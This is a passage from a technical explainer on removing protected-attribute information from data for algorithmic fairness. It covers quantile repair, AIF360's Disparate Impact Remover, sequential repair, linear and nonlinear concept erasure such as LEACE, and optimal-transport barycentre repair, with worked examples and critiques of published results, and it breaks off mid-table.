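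Breaking ties at random solves this. If the lender puts people with the same postcode in a random order before ranking them, both groups end up with 20% at 0, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. The best model using these values is correct for about 57% of borrowers, the same as when the lender moved randomly chosen people between postcodes in the first section. However, two borrowers with the same race and postcode can receive different repaired values by chance.

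Unordered categories, such as occupation, have no ranks. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) extended the repair to them in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. They wanted to measure how much a finished model relies on a feature, directly or through proxies, by removing all trace of the feature from the data and seeing how far the model's accuracy falls. They set each category's target share to the median of the groups' shares. They then solve a minimum-cost flow problem, the kind used to plan shipments at the lowest cost, to find how many records must move from one category to another. The choice of which records to move is arbitrary.

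With more than two groups, the median shares may not add up to 1. Suppose three groups of equal size each have 80% of their members in a different occupation and 10% in each of the other two. The median share of every occupation is then 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30%. Adler and colleagues assign the leftover records at random in proportion to the target shares. In this example, 70% of people would receive a random occupation, which would remove most of the information occupation could provide about the label.

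### Small groups and quantile bins

Real groups are finite and usually differ in size, so a rank in one group may have no exact counterpart in another. Feldman and colleagues use as many quantile bins as the smallest group has members. They divide each of the other groups into the same number of bins and represent each bin by its median value. The target for a bin is the median of the groups' representative values for that bin.

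A small group therefore limits the detail that everyone keeps. If one group has 20 members and another has 2,000, there are 20 bins, and each holds 100 members of the larger group. After full repair, the 100 people in each bin share one value, however much they differed before.

Random variation in the small group also affects everyone else's repaired values. With two groups, the target for the top bin is halfway between the highest value in the small group and the typical value in the large group's top bin. If the best-paid person in the small group earned £100,000 more, the repaired incomes of the top 100 people in the large group would rise by £50,000. Combining protected attributes makes this problem more likely, because each combination is smaller than the groups it comes from.

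### The Disparate Impact Remover in software

Most people who use this repair probably encounter it as the Disparate Impact Remover in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python toolkit. The user names one protected attribute and sets a repair level λ between 0 and 1, with full repair as the default. AIF360 passes the features, all stored as numbers, to BlackBoxAuditing, a package that implements both Feldman's and Adler's methods. It then copies the repaired values into a new dataset and leaves the labels unchanged. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, wrongly describes the Remover as changing the labels.

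Several details of the AIF360 version can catch users out.

- The output still contains the protected attribute, because the code restores that column after the repair. Anyone who trains a model on the output has to delete it first.
- When a dataset has several protected attributes, the code always restores the values of the first one. If the user repairs for the second, its column ends up holding the first attribute's values.
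- Users of the toolkit commonly encode an unordered category as a set of yes/no columns. The Remover treats these as ordinary numbers, although they are almost entirely ties.
- The Remover works out a new target each time it runs. The AIF360 documentation warns that it transforms test data in the same way as training data only if the feature distributions within each group match.

BlackBoxAuditing's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)* lets users name several protected features and exclude other features from repair. Lale, a Python library that wraps the AIF360 version, also accepts several protected attributes, but its reference group contains only people who are in the reference group for every attribute. For race and sex, this could put white men in one group and everyone else in another, a coarser division than the four groups in Feldman and colleagues' experiment.

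Two recent benchmarks built on AIF360 report that the Remover does almost nothing, but neither is strong evidence against the algorithm. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, found a disparate impact ratio of 0.360 on Adult both before and after the repair, and concluded that preserving ranks is not enough to correct entrenched disparities. But they calculated that ratio from the dataset's labels, which the repair never changes, so it would be the same however well the repair worked. They also report a consistency score, which compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. Changing the features should usually change which records are most similar, yet the scores before and after the repair were identical to three decimal places on all three datasets shown, so the altered features may not have entered the calculation.

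*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) did measure the predictions of trained models. It applied the Remover to synthetic data, generated with added noise so that the records reveal little about any real individual. Over 20 random seeds and a wide range of noise levels, the Remover barely reduced the gaps between groups, while reweighing reduced the gap in positive predictions more reliably. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute the Remover's poor results to their set-up, which prepared the data identically for every method and did not meet the Remover's assumptions. The results are a good reason not to treat the Remover as an interchangeable option in a standard pipeline, but they are weaker evidence of how the repair performs on features that suit it.

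Repair had more favourable results in a test of MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, the version in the commercial software MATLAB. This version repairs only continuous features, uses at most 100 quantile bins, and stores the transformation for use on new data. MathWorks demonstrates it on Adult with race as the protected attribute and five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. After full repair, the test accuracy of a boosted ensemble of classifiers fell only from 80.2% to 79.6%. The ratios below compare each group with white people, using the dataset's racial categories.

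| Group | Ratio before repair | Ratio after full repair |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Three of the four groups moved to within 0.14 of parity, but the ratio for Black people hardly changed and stayed well below 0.8. If the repaired features had been independent of race, all four ratios would have been close to 1. Ties are one possible cause, since most people in the dataset have no capital gains or losses. Another is that the ratios use survey weights, which the repair ignores. The classifier may also have picked up racial differences in how the five features vary together, which the repair does not address. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their own method removes all of an attribute's influence, because it alters one feature at a time.

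## Removing dependence carried by several features together

Repairing each feature separately can fail completely when only a combination of features reveals the group. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the data contain two yes/no features. X₁ is a fair coin toss for everyone. X₂ equals X₁ in the advantaged group and is its opposite in the disadvantaged group.

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of disadvantaged group | Share of advantaged group |
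|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Half of each group has a 1 in X₁, and half of each group has a 1 in X₂, so neither feature alone helps predict S (the lowest balanced error rate is 0.5). Together they identify the group with certainty (the lowest balanced error rate is 0), because the two values match for everyone in the advantaged group and for no one in the other. Since each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, the separate repair in the previous section (with ties broken at random) leaves every value unchanged.

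### Repairing the features in sequence

Johndrow and Lum repair the features one after another and take the earlier repairs into account each time.

1. They repair X₁ by rank within each group, as in separate repair. This gives X̃₁.
2. They rank X₂ only among people who have the same S and the same X̃₁, then convert that rank to a value in the target distribution for X₂.
3. They continue in this way, ranking each feature among people who match on S and on every feature repaired so far.

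In symbols,

X̃ⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹( F(Xⱼ | S, X̃₁, …, X̃ⱼ₋₁) ),

where Fⱼ is the target distribution for feature j. Johndrow and Lum suggest using the feature's distribution in the whole population, so that users of the repaired data still see its original overall spread. Tree-based models depend only on the order of the values, so for them the choice of target hardly matters.

Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 within every set of matching people. X̃ⱼ therefore has the same distribution whatever the values of S and the earlier repaired features, and

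p(x̃ | s) = ∏ⱼ p(x̃ⱼ | x̃₁, …, x̃ⱼ₋₁, s) = ∏ⱼ p(x̃ⱼ).

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so the repaired features are jointly independent of the group.

In a real dataset, few people match on several features at once, so Johndrow and Lum estimate the conditional distributions with regression models. This lets them handle groups too small for reliable quantiles and use a continuous protected attribute, such as parental income, without dividing it into bands.

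### Random draws for counts and yes/no features

For counts and yes/no features, Johndrow and Lum break ties at random, as the lender did with postcodes in the previous section. Each value covers an interval of ranks, so they draw a rank at random from that interval and look up the target value there. Suppose 40% of the disadvantaged group have no prior arrests, 30% have one and 30% have two, and the shares in the advantaged group are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the groups are the same size, the target shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Ranks below 0.5 become 0, ranks from 0.5 to 0.8 become 1, and higher ranks become 2.

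| Group | Prior arrests | Interval of ranks | Repaired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | always 0 |
| Disadvantaged | 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 (one third) or 1 (two thirds) |
| Disadvantaged | 2 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 (one third) or 2 (two thirds) |
| Advantaged | 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 (five sixths) or 1 (one sixth) |
| Advantaged | 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 (two thirds) or 2 (one third) |
| Advantaged | 2 | 0.9 to 1 | always 2 |

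Both groups end up with the target shares. Johndrow and Lum repeat the whole repair 50 times and average the results so that an individual's prediction isn't determined by chance.

In the coin example, X₂ has only one possible value once S and X̃₁ are known, so its interval runs from 0 to 1 and the draw amounts to a new coin toss. The pair no longer reveals the group, but X̃₂ is pure noise.

### Lost correlations, feature order and model errors

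The product formula also implies that the repaired features are independent of one another, but independence from S requires only that any relationship between the features be the same in every group.

Suppose income and savings, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 in each group, and the groups don't differ, so the data need no repair. Repairing income (X₁) first and then savings (X₂) still replaces savings with (X₂ − 0.8X₁)/0.6, so a person one standard deviation above average on both gets a repaired savings value of 0.33. A linear model loses no accuracy, because savings can be recovered from the repaired values as 0.8X̃₁ + 0.6X̃₂. But the column now measures savings relative to income, which may confuse anyone who reads it as savings. With counts and yes/no features, the random draws used in the repair also destroy information.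 Joint repair by optimal transport, covered in the next section, can keep the correlations.

Repairing the features in any order gives independence, but the order can determine how useful the repaired data are. In the coin example, let the label Y equal X₂. If the repair starts with X₁, X̃₂ becomes noise and X̃₁ matches Y in one group and is its opposite in the other, so no model can beat guessing. If the repair starts with X₂, that feature is unchanged and predicts Y perfectly. Johndrow and Lum call the order arbitrary, but they start with the features whose distributions are most complicated, because a model with fewer variables to condition on can be more flexible.

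How close the repaired features come to independence also depends on how accurate the fitted models are. More data reduce random error but don't fix a model of the wrong form, such as one that omits an important interaction. For this reason, Johndrow and Lum advise against automating the procedure. They check whether each feature's estimated ranks are spread evenly within each racial group, then measure the association between every pair of variables in the repaired data. These checks can miss dependence that appears only when several features are combined. The original coin data would pass both, because any two of S, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Training a flexible classifier to predict S from all the repaired features at once would be a stronger check.

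### The simulation and the Broward County results

Johndrow and Lum compared no repair, separate repair and joint repair on 10,000 simulated records. S is a fair coin toss and X₁ is normally distributed with mean 4 + S and variance 1. X₂ is a count from a Poisson distribution whose mean μ satisfies

log μ = −1 + ½X₁S + X₁/10 + S/6.

The outcome Y is normally distributed with mean 2X₁ + X₂ + S. X₂ rises steeply with X₁ when S = 1 and only slightly when S = 0, so the groups differ in how the features vary together.

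A linear regression on the unrepaired features gave the two groups very different distributions of predictions. Repairing each feature separately narrowed the difference, but the group with S = 1 kept a much longer tail of high predictions. When the features were repaired jointly, the two distributions nearly coincided.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of separate repair. For that version, Johndrow and Lum assumed that X₂ follows a Poisson distribution within each group, whose variance equals its mean. But under their settings, the variance in the group with S = 1 is more than five times the mean. Part of the long tail therefore comes from the poorly fitting model and would not have appeared if they had ranked people by their observed counts.

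For the Broward County records, Johndrow and Lum repaired age first, then adult prior offences, the three juvenile counts and finally sex. They ranked age directly within each racial group, modelled the counts with regressions that allow for many zeros, and used logistic regression for sex. A random forest trained on the repaired data gave nearly identical distributions of predicted risk for every racial group, and its AUC for predicting re-arrest fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Logistic regression also gave similar predictions across groups with little loss of accuracy, although they show those results only as graphs.

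The next table gives the random forest's results before and after repair, with a predicted probability of one half as the cut-off.

| Measure | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 67% → 70% |
| False positive rate | 24% → 18% | 13% → 22% | 12% → 19% |
| Share of flagged people who were re-arrested | 71% → 75% | 67% → 63% | 66% → 65% |

The gap in false positive rates between African Americans and Caucasians shrank from 11 points to 4 and changed direction, while the gap in the last row grew from 4 points to 12. Johndrow and Lum give these comparisons limited weight because they distrust the re-arrest label.

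### Subtracting what S predicts linearly

Modelling every feature's full distribution takes a lot of work. Aliverti, Lum, Johndrow and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, call it burdensome even for 64 features. Linear methods take far less work because they equalise only the groups' averages.

CorrelationRemover, a tool in the open-source Python toolkit Fairlearn, subtracts the part of each feature that a linear regression on S predicts:

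X̃ = X − λb(S − S̄), with b = Cov(X, S) / Var(S).

Here S̄ is the average of S, and with two groups, b is the difference between their means. At λ = 1, no feature is correlated with S. The tool drops the protected attribute from the output. According to Fairlearn, the tool should suit linear and generalised linear models best, because zero correlation doesn't imply independence.

The lender's postcode example from the first section shows how much group information this adjustment can leave behind. With north coded as 0 and south as 1, the mean is 0.2 for disadvantaged borrowers and 0.8 for advantaged borrowers, so the tool adds 0.3 to every value in the first group and subtracts 0.3 from every value in the second.

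| Group | Postcode | Share of group | Value after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | North | 80% | 0.3 |
| Disadvantaged | South | 20% | 1.3 |
| Advantaged | North | 20% | −0.3 |
| Advantaged | South | 80% | 0.7 |

Both groups now average 0.5, but each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could identify everyone's race. Even a linear model gives unequal approval rates, because zero correlation equalises the groups' average scores but not the share of each group above a cut-off. A linear regression trained on these values predicts a repayment probability above one half for everyone whose value exceeds 0.5. Those people are exactly the southerners, so the model still approves 20% of one group and 80% of the other.

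Aliverti and colleagues use a related method that compresses the features into fewer combined columns, then subtracts from each the part that S predicts. They tested it on the Broward County data, using 64 columns of original features and their interactions, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
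| Logistic regression | 0.712 | 0.708 | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| Random forest | 0.712 | 0.642 | 67.1% | 60.6% |

Aliverti and colleagues describe the result as almost a "free lunch", which is a fair description for the logistic regression but not for the random forest. The forest lost far more accuracy than it did under Johndrow and Lum's repair, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different columns.

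### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what linear removal can guarantee. They wanted to erase a concept such as gender from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- Every feature has zero covariance with S.
- All groups have the same average value on every feature.
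- No linear predictor of S does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss function (a standard class of penalties for errors).

Equal averages are enough because any linear predictor of group membership then has the same average score in every group. Under a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss from giving everyone in it that average score, so guessing that constant score for everyone is at least as good as using the predictor.

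Many transformations meet these conditions. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear transformation of the features that meets them with the smallest average squared change. It rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with S, and then undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to

X̃ = X − Cov(X, S) · (Ŝ − S̄) / Var(Ŝ),

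where Ŝ is the best linear guess of S from all the features. CorrelationRemover subtracts the part of each feature that goes with S itself, while LEACE subtracts the part that goes with this guess. Once fitted, LEACE therefore doesn't need to know a new person's group.

Belrose and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and S are independent, each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + S. Subtracting X₁ from X₂ therefore recovers S exactly. LEACE leaves X₁ unchanged and replaces X₂ with X₂ − S, which equals X₁. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 if X₂ were set to zero for everyone. When there is only one feature and it correlates with S, LEACE has no other feature to use and must make it constant, so every borrower's postcode in the lender's data would become 0.5.

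In a test on short biographies, with gender as S and profession as the label, applying LEACE to the embeddings reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The results after retraining are more relevant to data repair, where people train new models on the altered data.

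LEACE wouldn't change the coin data, because both features already have zero covariance with S. Aliverti and colleagues suggest adding products of features before linear removal. If 0 is recoded as −1, the product X₁X₂ is 1 for the advantaged group and −1 for the other, so the removal would erase the product column. But X₁ and X₂ would remain, and a neural network or decision tree could recompute the product from them.

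*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much nonlinear information remains after LEACE. The tests used embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

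Linear information can also survive among people with the same label. Let q be the share of people with a positive label. For people with label y, let C_y be the covariance between the features and S, m_y the average of the features, and r_y the share who belong to the advantaged group. Then

Cov(X, S) = (1 − q)C₀ + qC₁ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(r₁ − r₀).

LEACE makes the left-hand side zero. If the groups' base rates differ and the features still help a linear model predict Y, the last term isn't zero, so C₀ and C₁ can't both be zero. Someone who knows the labels can then partly predict S with a linear model.

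He and colleagues examined this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers that also received the diagnosis still detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.77. LEACE also cut a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, but a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Subtracting what S predicts, as CorrelationRemover does, was worse for privacy than leaving the embeddings unaltered, because it raised neural networks' AUC for tubes within a diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14.

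### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. Researchers have still tried to do this with several methods from 2025 and 2026, mostly on text embeddings.

An older idea was to map the features into a much larger set of nonlinear features and erase S linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this stops only classifiers that are linear in the new features. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to lower HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, between each network's output and S, and to keep that output related to the original features and, if available, the labels. Between networks, another step makes the useful information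 easier for the next one to preserve.

Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear classifiers to predict S from the altered features and recorded the most accurate result. On three text datasets, S remained predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, and close to chance after Obliviator. The loss of utility depended heavily on the starting embeddings. When these came from a DeepSeek language model and Obliviator had access to the labels, accuracy in predicting profession fell only slightly. The loss was larger without the labels, or when S and Y were strongly associated in the sample. Akbari and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent conflict between hiding S and predicting Y comes from the embeddings rather than from how S and Y are related in the world.

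Other methods restrict what the altered data can contain. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project embeddings onto fewer dimensions while matching the groups' distributions. S becomes steadily harder to recover as they keep fewer dimensions, and at some settings classifiers predict it little better than chance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that maps one group's members exactly onto another's. In a four-point example, no classifier can separate the groups after this mapping, whereas a curved boundary still separates them after LEACE.

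*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* comes closest to a general guarantee. An encoder network produces the altered features, and a decoder must rebuild the originals from these features and S. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and dependence between the altered features and S, measured by HSIC. If the rebuilding is perfect and the altered features are independent of S, they keep as much information about the originals as any features independent of S can. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of S, which is rarely true when S is race and income is worth keeping. Training on finite data may also fail to achieve perfect rebuilding and full independence.

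Johndrow and Lum's repair would meet the same two conditions if the features were continuous and the fitted models exactly right, since anyone who knew S could then reverse the repair. Both approaches therefore depend on how well a model fits the data. A person can check each regression for a table with six columns, but checking a neural network is much harder.

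## Repair by optimal transport, and why partial repair can fail

Matching quantiles works for a single feature because everyone in a group can be ranked by it. With several features there is no such ranking, since one borrower may earn more than another but have less saved. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that goes back to a 1781 paper by Gaspard Monge, instead looks for the smallest total change that would move one group's records onto the other's, counting all the features at once.

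### Matching two groups at the lowest cost

Take two borrowers from each group, with income in tens of thousands of pounds and savings in thousands (the figures are invented).

| Borrower | Group | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disadvantaged | 2 | 1 |
| B | Disadvantaged | 4 | 3 |
| C | Advantaged | 4 | 1 |
| D | Advantaged | 6 | 5 |

The cost of moving one record onto another is the squared distance between them. Moving A to C costs 2² + 0² = 4, and moving B to D costs 2² + 2² = 8, for a total of 12. Moving A to D and B to C instead costs 32 + 4 = 36. The first matching is therefore optimal, even though no pair is closer than B and C.

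In general, a transport plan γ states how much weight goes from each value x₀ in one group to each value x₁ in the other. It must use up all the weight in the first group and reproduce the second group exactly. The squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions P₀ and P₁ is the cost of the best plan:

W²(P₀, P₁) = min over γ of Σ γ(x₀, x₁) ‖x₀ − x₁‖².

For the four borrowers, each pair carries half the weight, so W² = 6 and W is about 2.45. The version used earlier for single features averaged the distances without squaring them. With squaring, one long move counts for more than several short ones that cover the same total distance.

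The transport plan depends on the units of the features. If the lender recorded income in pounds and savings in thousands of pounds, income would dominate every distance and savings would have almost no effect on the plan. Practitioners usually put the features on a common scale first, but the choice of scale can also change the matching.

### Barycentres and quantile averaging

The next choice is where the two groups should meet. Write π₀ and π₁ for the groups' shares of the population. The barycentre is the distribution Q that minimises

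π₀W²(P₀, Q) + π₁W²(P₁, Q).

With two groups, the optimal matching determines the barycentre. Both records in a matched pair move to π₀x₀ + π₁x₁, so the disadvantaged record moves a share π₁ of the way towards its match and the advantaged record a share π₀. A and C move to income 3 and savings 1, and B and D move to 5 and 4. As del Barrio and colleagues note, finding the barycentre of two groups is therefore no harder than finding the best plan between them.

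With one feature, the cheapest plan matches people of equal rank, and the barycentre's value at rank u is

F_B⁻¹(u) = π₀F₀⁻¹(u) + π₁F₁⁻¹(u).

This is quantile averaging. At each rank, the weighted average is the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the two groups' values. If the groups are the same size, this average is Feldman and colleagues' midpoint, so the invented SAT scores would again have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

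The two rules give different results when the groups differ in size. In the earlier example, the groups are 250 points apart at a given rank, and one group makes up 90% of the population.

| Target at that rank | Smaller group moves | Larger group moves | Average move | Average squared move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 125 | 125 | 125 | 15,625 |
| Larger group's value | 250 | 0 | 25 | 6,250 |
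| Barycentre | 225 | 25 | 45 | 5,625 |

Most of the change falls on the minority because the barycentre minimises the average change over the whole population. This may be unwelcome where people see their own altered records.

### Total repair of several features

Total repair moves every record to its place in the barycentre. If T_s is the optimal map from group s to the barycentre, the repaired data are X̃ = T_S(X). Both groups then have the same joint distribution of features, so the independence argument applies to every model trained on X̃. Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues published the method in 2019 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and later papers usually cite it under Gordaliza's name.

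Unlike the sequential repair in the previous section, optimal transport changes the data only as much as needed to make the groups' distributions match. If income and savings already have the same joint distribution in both groups, the distance between the groups is zero and every record keeps its values. If the groups are normally distributed and differ only in their means, transport shifts every record in a group by the same amount, so the correlation between income and savings within each group stays the same.

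The coin example shows a limit of optimal transport. The disadvantaged group sits at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the advantaged group at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every move from one group to the other has a squared distance of 1, so two different matchings have the same total squared distance. The first pairs people with the same X₁, which keeps X₁ unchanged and sets X₂ to 0.5 for everyone. The second pairs people with the same X₂, which keeps X₂ unchanged and sets X₁ to 0.5. Both hide the group completely, but if the label equals X₂, the second allows perfect prediction and the first allows none. Optimal transport doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favor the useful matching.

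### A bound on the added error

del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycentre with a bound on how much accuracy the repair can cost. Let η_s(x) be the probability that someone in group s with features x has a positive label. The bound assumes that this probability changes smoothly, by at most L for each unit of distance:

|η_s(x) − η_s(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

(The usual name for this is a Lipschitz condition.) If Q is the common distribution after repair, the theorem states that

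lowest error using X̃ − lowest error using X and S ≤ 2√2 L [ π₀W²(P₀, Q) + π₁W²(P₁, Q) ]^½.

The proof takes the best classifier for the original data, which predicts a positive label when η_s(x) is above one half, and applies it to the repaired records.

1. Its decision about a person changes only if η_s lies on opposite sides of one half at the old and new values.
2. A changed decision adds 2|η_s(x) − ½| to the expected error, which is at most 2|η_s(x) − η_s(x̃)|.
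3. By the smoothness assumption, that is at most 2L times the distance the record moved.
4. The average distance moved is no greater than the root of the average squared distance, which is the square root in the bound.

(These steps give a constant of 2L. The extra √2 comes from a looser inequality in the original proof.)

The barycentre minimises the expression in square brackets by definition, so it also minimises the bound. The minimum has a simple form. The first group is π₁W from the barycentre and the second is π₀W from it, where W is the distance between the groups, so the sum is

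π₀π₁²W² + π₁π₀²W² = π₀π₁W².

The bound is therefore 2√2 L √(π₀π₁) W. The last line of the 2018 preprint leaves out the square root, which would make the bound proportional to π₀π₁W².

Suppose the groups are equally large and one standard deviation apart, and the chance of repayment changes by at most 10 percentage points per standard deviation. The added error is at most 2√2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or about 14 percentage points. If one group makes up only 10% of the population, the bound is 8.5 points. If the groups are equally large but the chance of repayment can change by up to 40 points per standard deviation, the bound is 57 points, which is uninformative because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

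The proof has a gap because its classifier still uses S, comparing η_s with one half separately for each group, which a model trained on X̃ alone can't do. Suppose that X is already independent of S and useless for prediction, and that 20% of one group and 80% of the other repay. The repair moves nothing, so the bound is zero. But if the groups are of equal size, the lowest error is 20% with S and 50% without it, so the theorem as stated is false in this case.

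The bound holds if people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups, as in the lender's data. Otherwise it applies only to a classifier that receives S along with the repaired features, and such a classifier may not treat the groups equally. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, restate the bound without the equal-chance condition.

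Even where it holds, the bound is a weak reason to prefer the barycentre, and del Barrio and colleagues treat it only as a guideline. For a single continuous feature, repairing to any continuous target preserves each person's rank within their group, so the best model trained on the repaired data has the same error whichever target is used. The target matters more when someone feeds repaired records to an existing model, which works best on values like those it was trained on, or when people have to read the values.

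### Why moving part of the way can leave the group visible

Feldman and colleagues' geometric repair, which moves each value only a fraction λ of the way, extends directly to several features:

X̃ = (1 − λ)X + λT_S(X).

Partial repair by a fraction λ reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups to 1 − λ times its original size. But how well anyone can guess group membership S depends on the total variation distance, which may not fall at all.

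del Barrio and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature and two equally large groups. Values in the disadvantaged group are spread evenly over the interval from K to K + 1, and values in the advantaged group over the interval from −K − 1 to −K. The barycentre is the interval from −½ to ½. After partial repair, each group still occupies an interval of length 1. The lower ends of the two intervals are

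(1 − λ)K − λ/2 and −(1 − λ)(K + 1) − λ/2,

and the difference between them is (1 − λ)(2K + 1). Two intervals of length 1 overlap only if their lower ends are less than 1 apart, so the total variation distance is

d = min( 1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1) ).

It stays at 1 until λ exceeds 2K/(2K + 1). For K = 4.5, that threshold is 0.9.

| λ | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | d | Lowest balanced error rate |
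|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 to 5.5 | −5.5 to −4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 3 | −3 to −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.9, with nine tenths of the repair done, the group is still as easy to guess as before. A model that approves everyone with a value below zero accepts the whole advantaged group and nobody else. Increasing K moves the threshold arbitrarily close to 1, so no fixed repair level below 1 is safe for every dataset.

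Partial repair can fail because two people to whom full repair would give the same feature values still have different values at every λ below 1, unless they started with the same ones. Partial repair brings their values closer, but a classifier can use any remaining difference, however small, to tell them apart.

Feldman and colleagues' combinatorial repair, which moves people along a list of existing values, does no better here. No recorded value lies between −4.5 and 4.5, so a person who moves part of the way along the list towards that gap still has a value from their own group's interval. Apart from rounding, the group remains perfectly predictable at every λ below 1. Even if Feldman and colleagues are right to conjecture that this repair hides S better as λ rises, the improvement may not come until λ reaches 1.

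### Random repair

del Barrio and colleagues propose to repair some records completely and leave the others alone. For each record, a weighted coin toss decides: with probability λ the record moves all the way to T_S(X), and otherwise it keeps its original values.

For any set A of feature values, the share of group s that falls in A afterwards is

P(X̃ ∈ A | S = s) = λQ(A) + (1 − λ)P_s(A).

The first term is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one group's share from the other's. This leaves 1 − λ times the original difference for every set A, so the total variation distance falls from d to exactly (1 − λ)d. Since d can't exceed 1, the new distance is at most 1 − λ, the bound that del Barrio and colleagues prove.

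In the interval example, random repair at λ = 0.9 reduces the distance from 1 to 0.1, while geometric repair leaves it at 1. That example is extreme because the groups don't overlap before repair. The table below adds two pairs of normal distributions with equal spread.

| Groups | d before repair | Geometric, λ = 0.5 | Random, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.9 | Random, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
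| Normal, 1 standard deviation apart | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Normal, 3 standard deviations apart | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Intervals, K = 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

When the groups overlap heavily, as they do on many real features, geometric and random repair hide S about equally well. Both move records the same distance on average, but geometric repair produces a smaller average squared change. At λ = 0.5, that change is a quarter of its value under full repair, compared with half for random repair. The main argument for random repair is that its guarantee holds for any data.

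That guarantee is an average over everyone, and it doesn't protect the people whose records stay untouched. In the interval example at λ = 0.9, a tenth of each group keep their original values, and each of those values reveals the person's group. These people are easy to identify, because repaired values lie between −½ and ½ and untouched ones don't. A model that approves only people below −4 accepts 10% of the advantaged group and none of the disadvantaged group, so its disparate impact ratio is zero.

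For a model that approves a share β of the disadvantaged group, a ratio above 0.8 is guaranteed only if (1 − λ)d is below β/4. With β = 0.3 and groups that don't overlap (d = 1), λ must exceed 0.925.

Like random tie-breaking, random repair can give two borrowers with the same race and features different records. Averaging each person's values over many random repairs would remove this difference, but the average is (1 − λ)X + λT_S(X), which is geometric repair and lacks the guarantee.

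If a model has already been trained, its error on the randomly repaired data is (1 − λ) times its error on the original data plus λ times its error on the fully repaired data. This formula doesn't hold for a new model trained on the mixture, because training fits that model to both kinds of record.

### Why one record may have to become several

The theory assumes continuous distributions, but a dataset is a finite list. If both groups have the same number of records, the best plan matches them one to one, and each pair shares a repaired value. With unequal numbers, some records must be matched with more than one record. Suppose the disadvantaged group has two people, with incomes of 20 and 40, and the advantaged group has three, with incomes of 30, 45 and 60. Each person has half of the group's weight in the first group and a third in the second. The person with 20 is matched with all the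 weight of the person with 30 and half the weight of the person with 45.

del Barrio and colleagues compare two ways of handling this. The first averages each person's destinations into a single value. The second splits the record into several weighted copies, one for each destination.

| Group | Original income | Averaged | Split (share of the record) |
|---|---|---|---|
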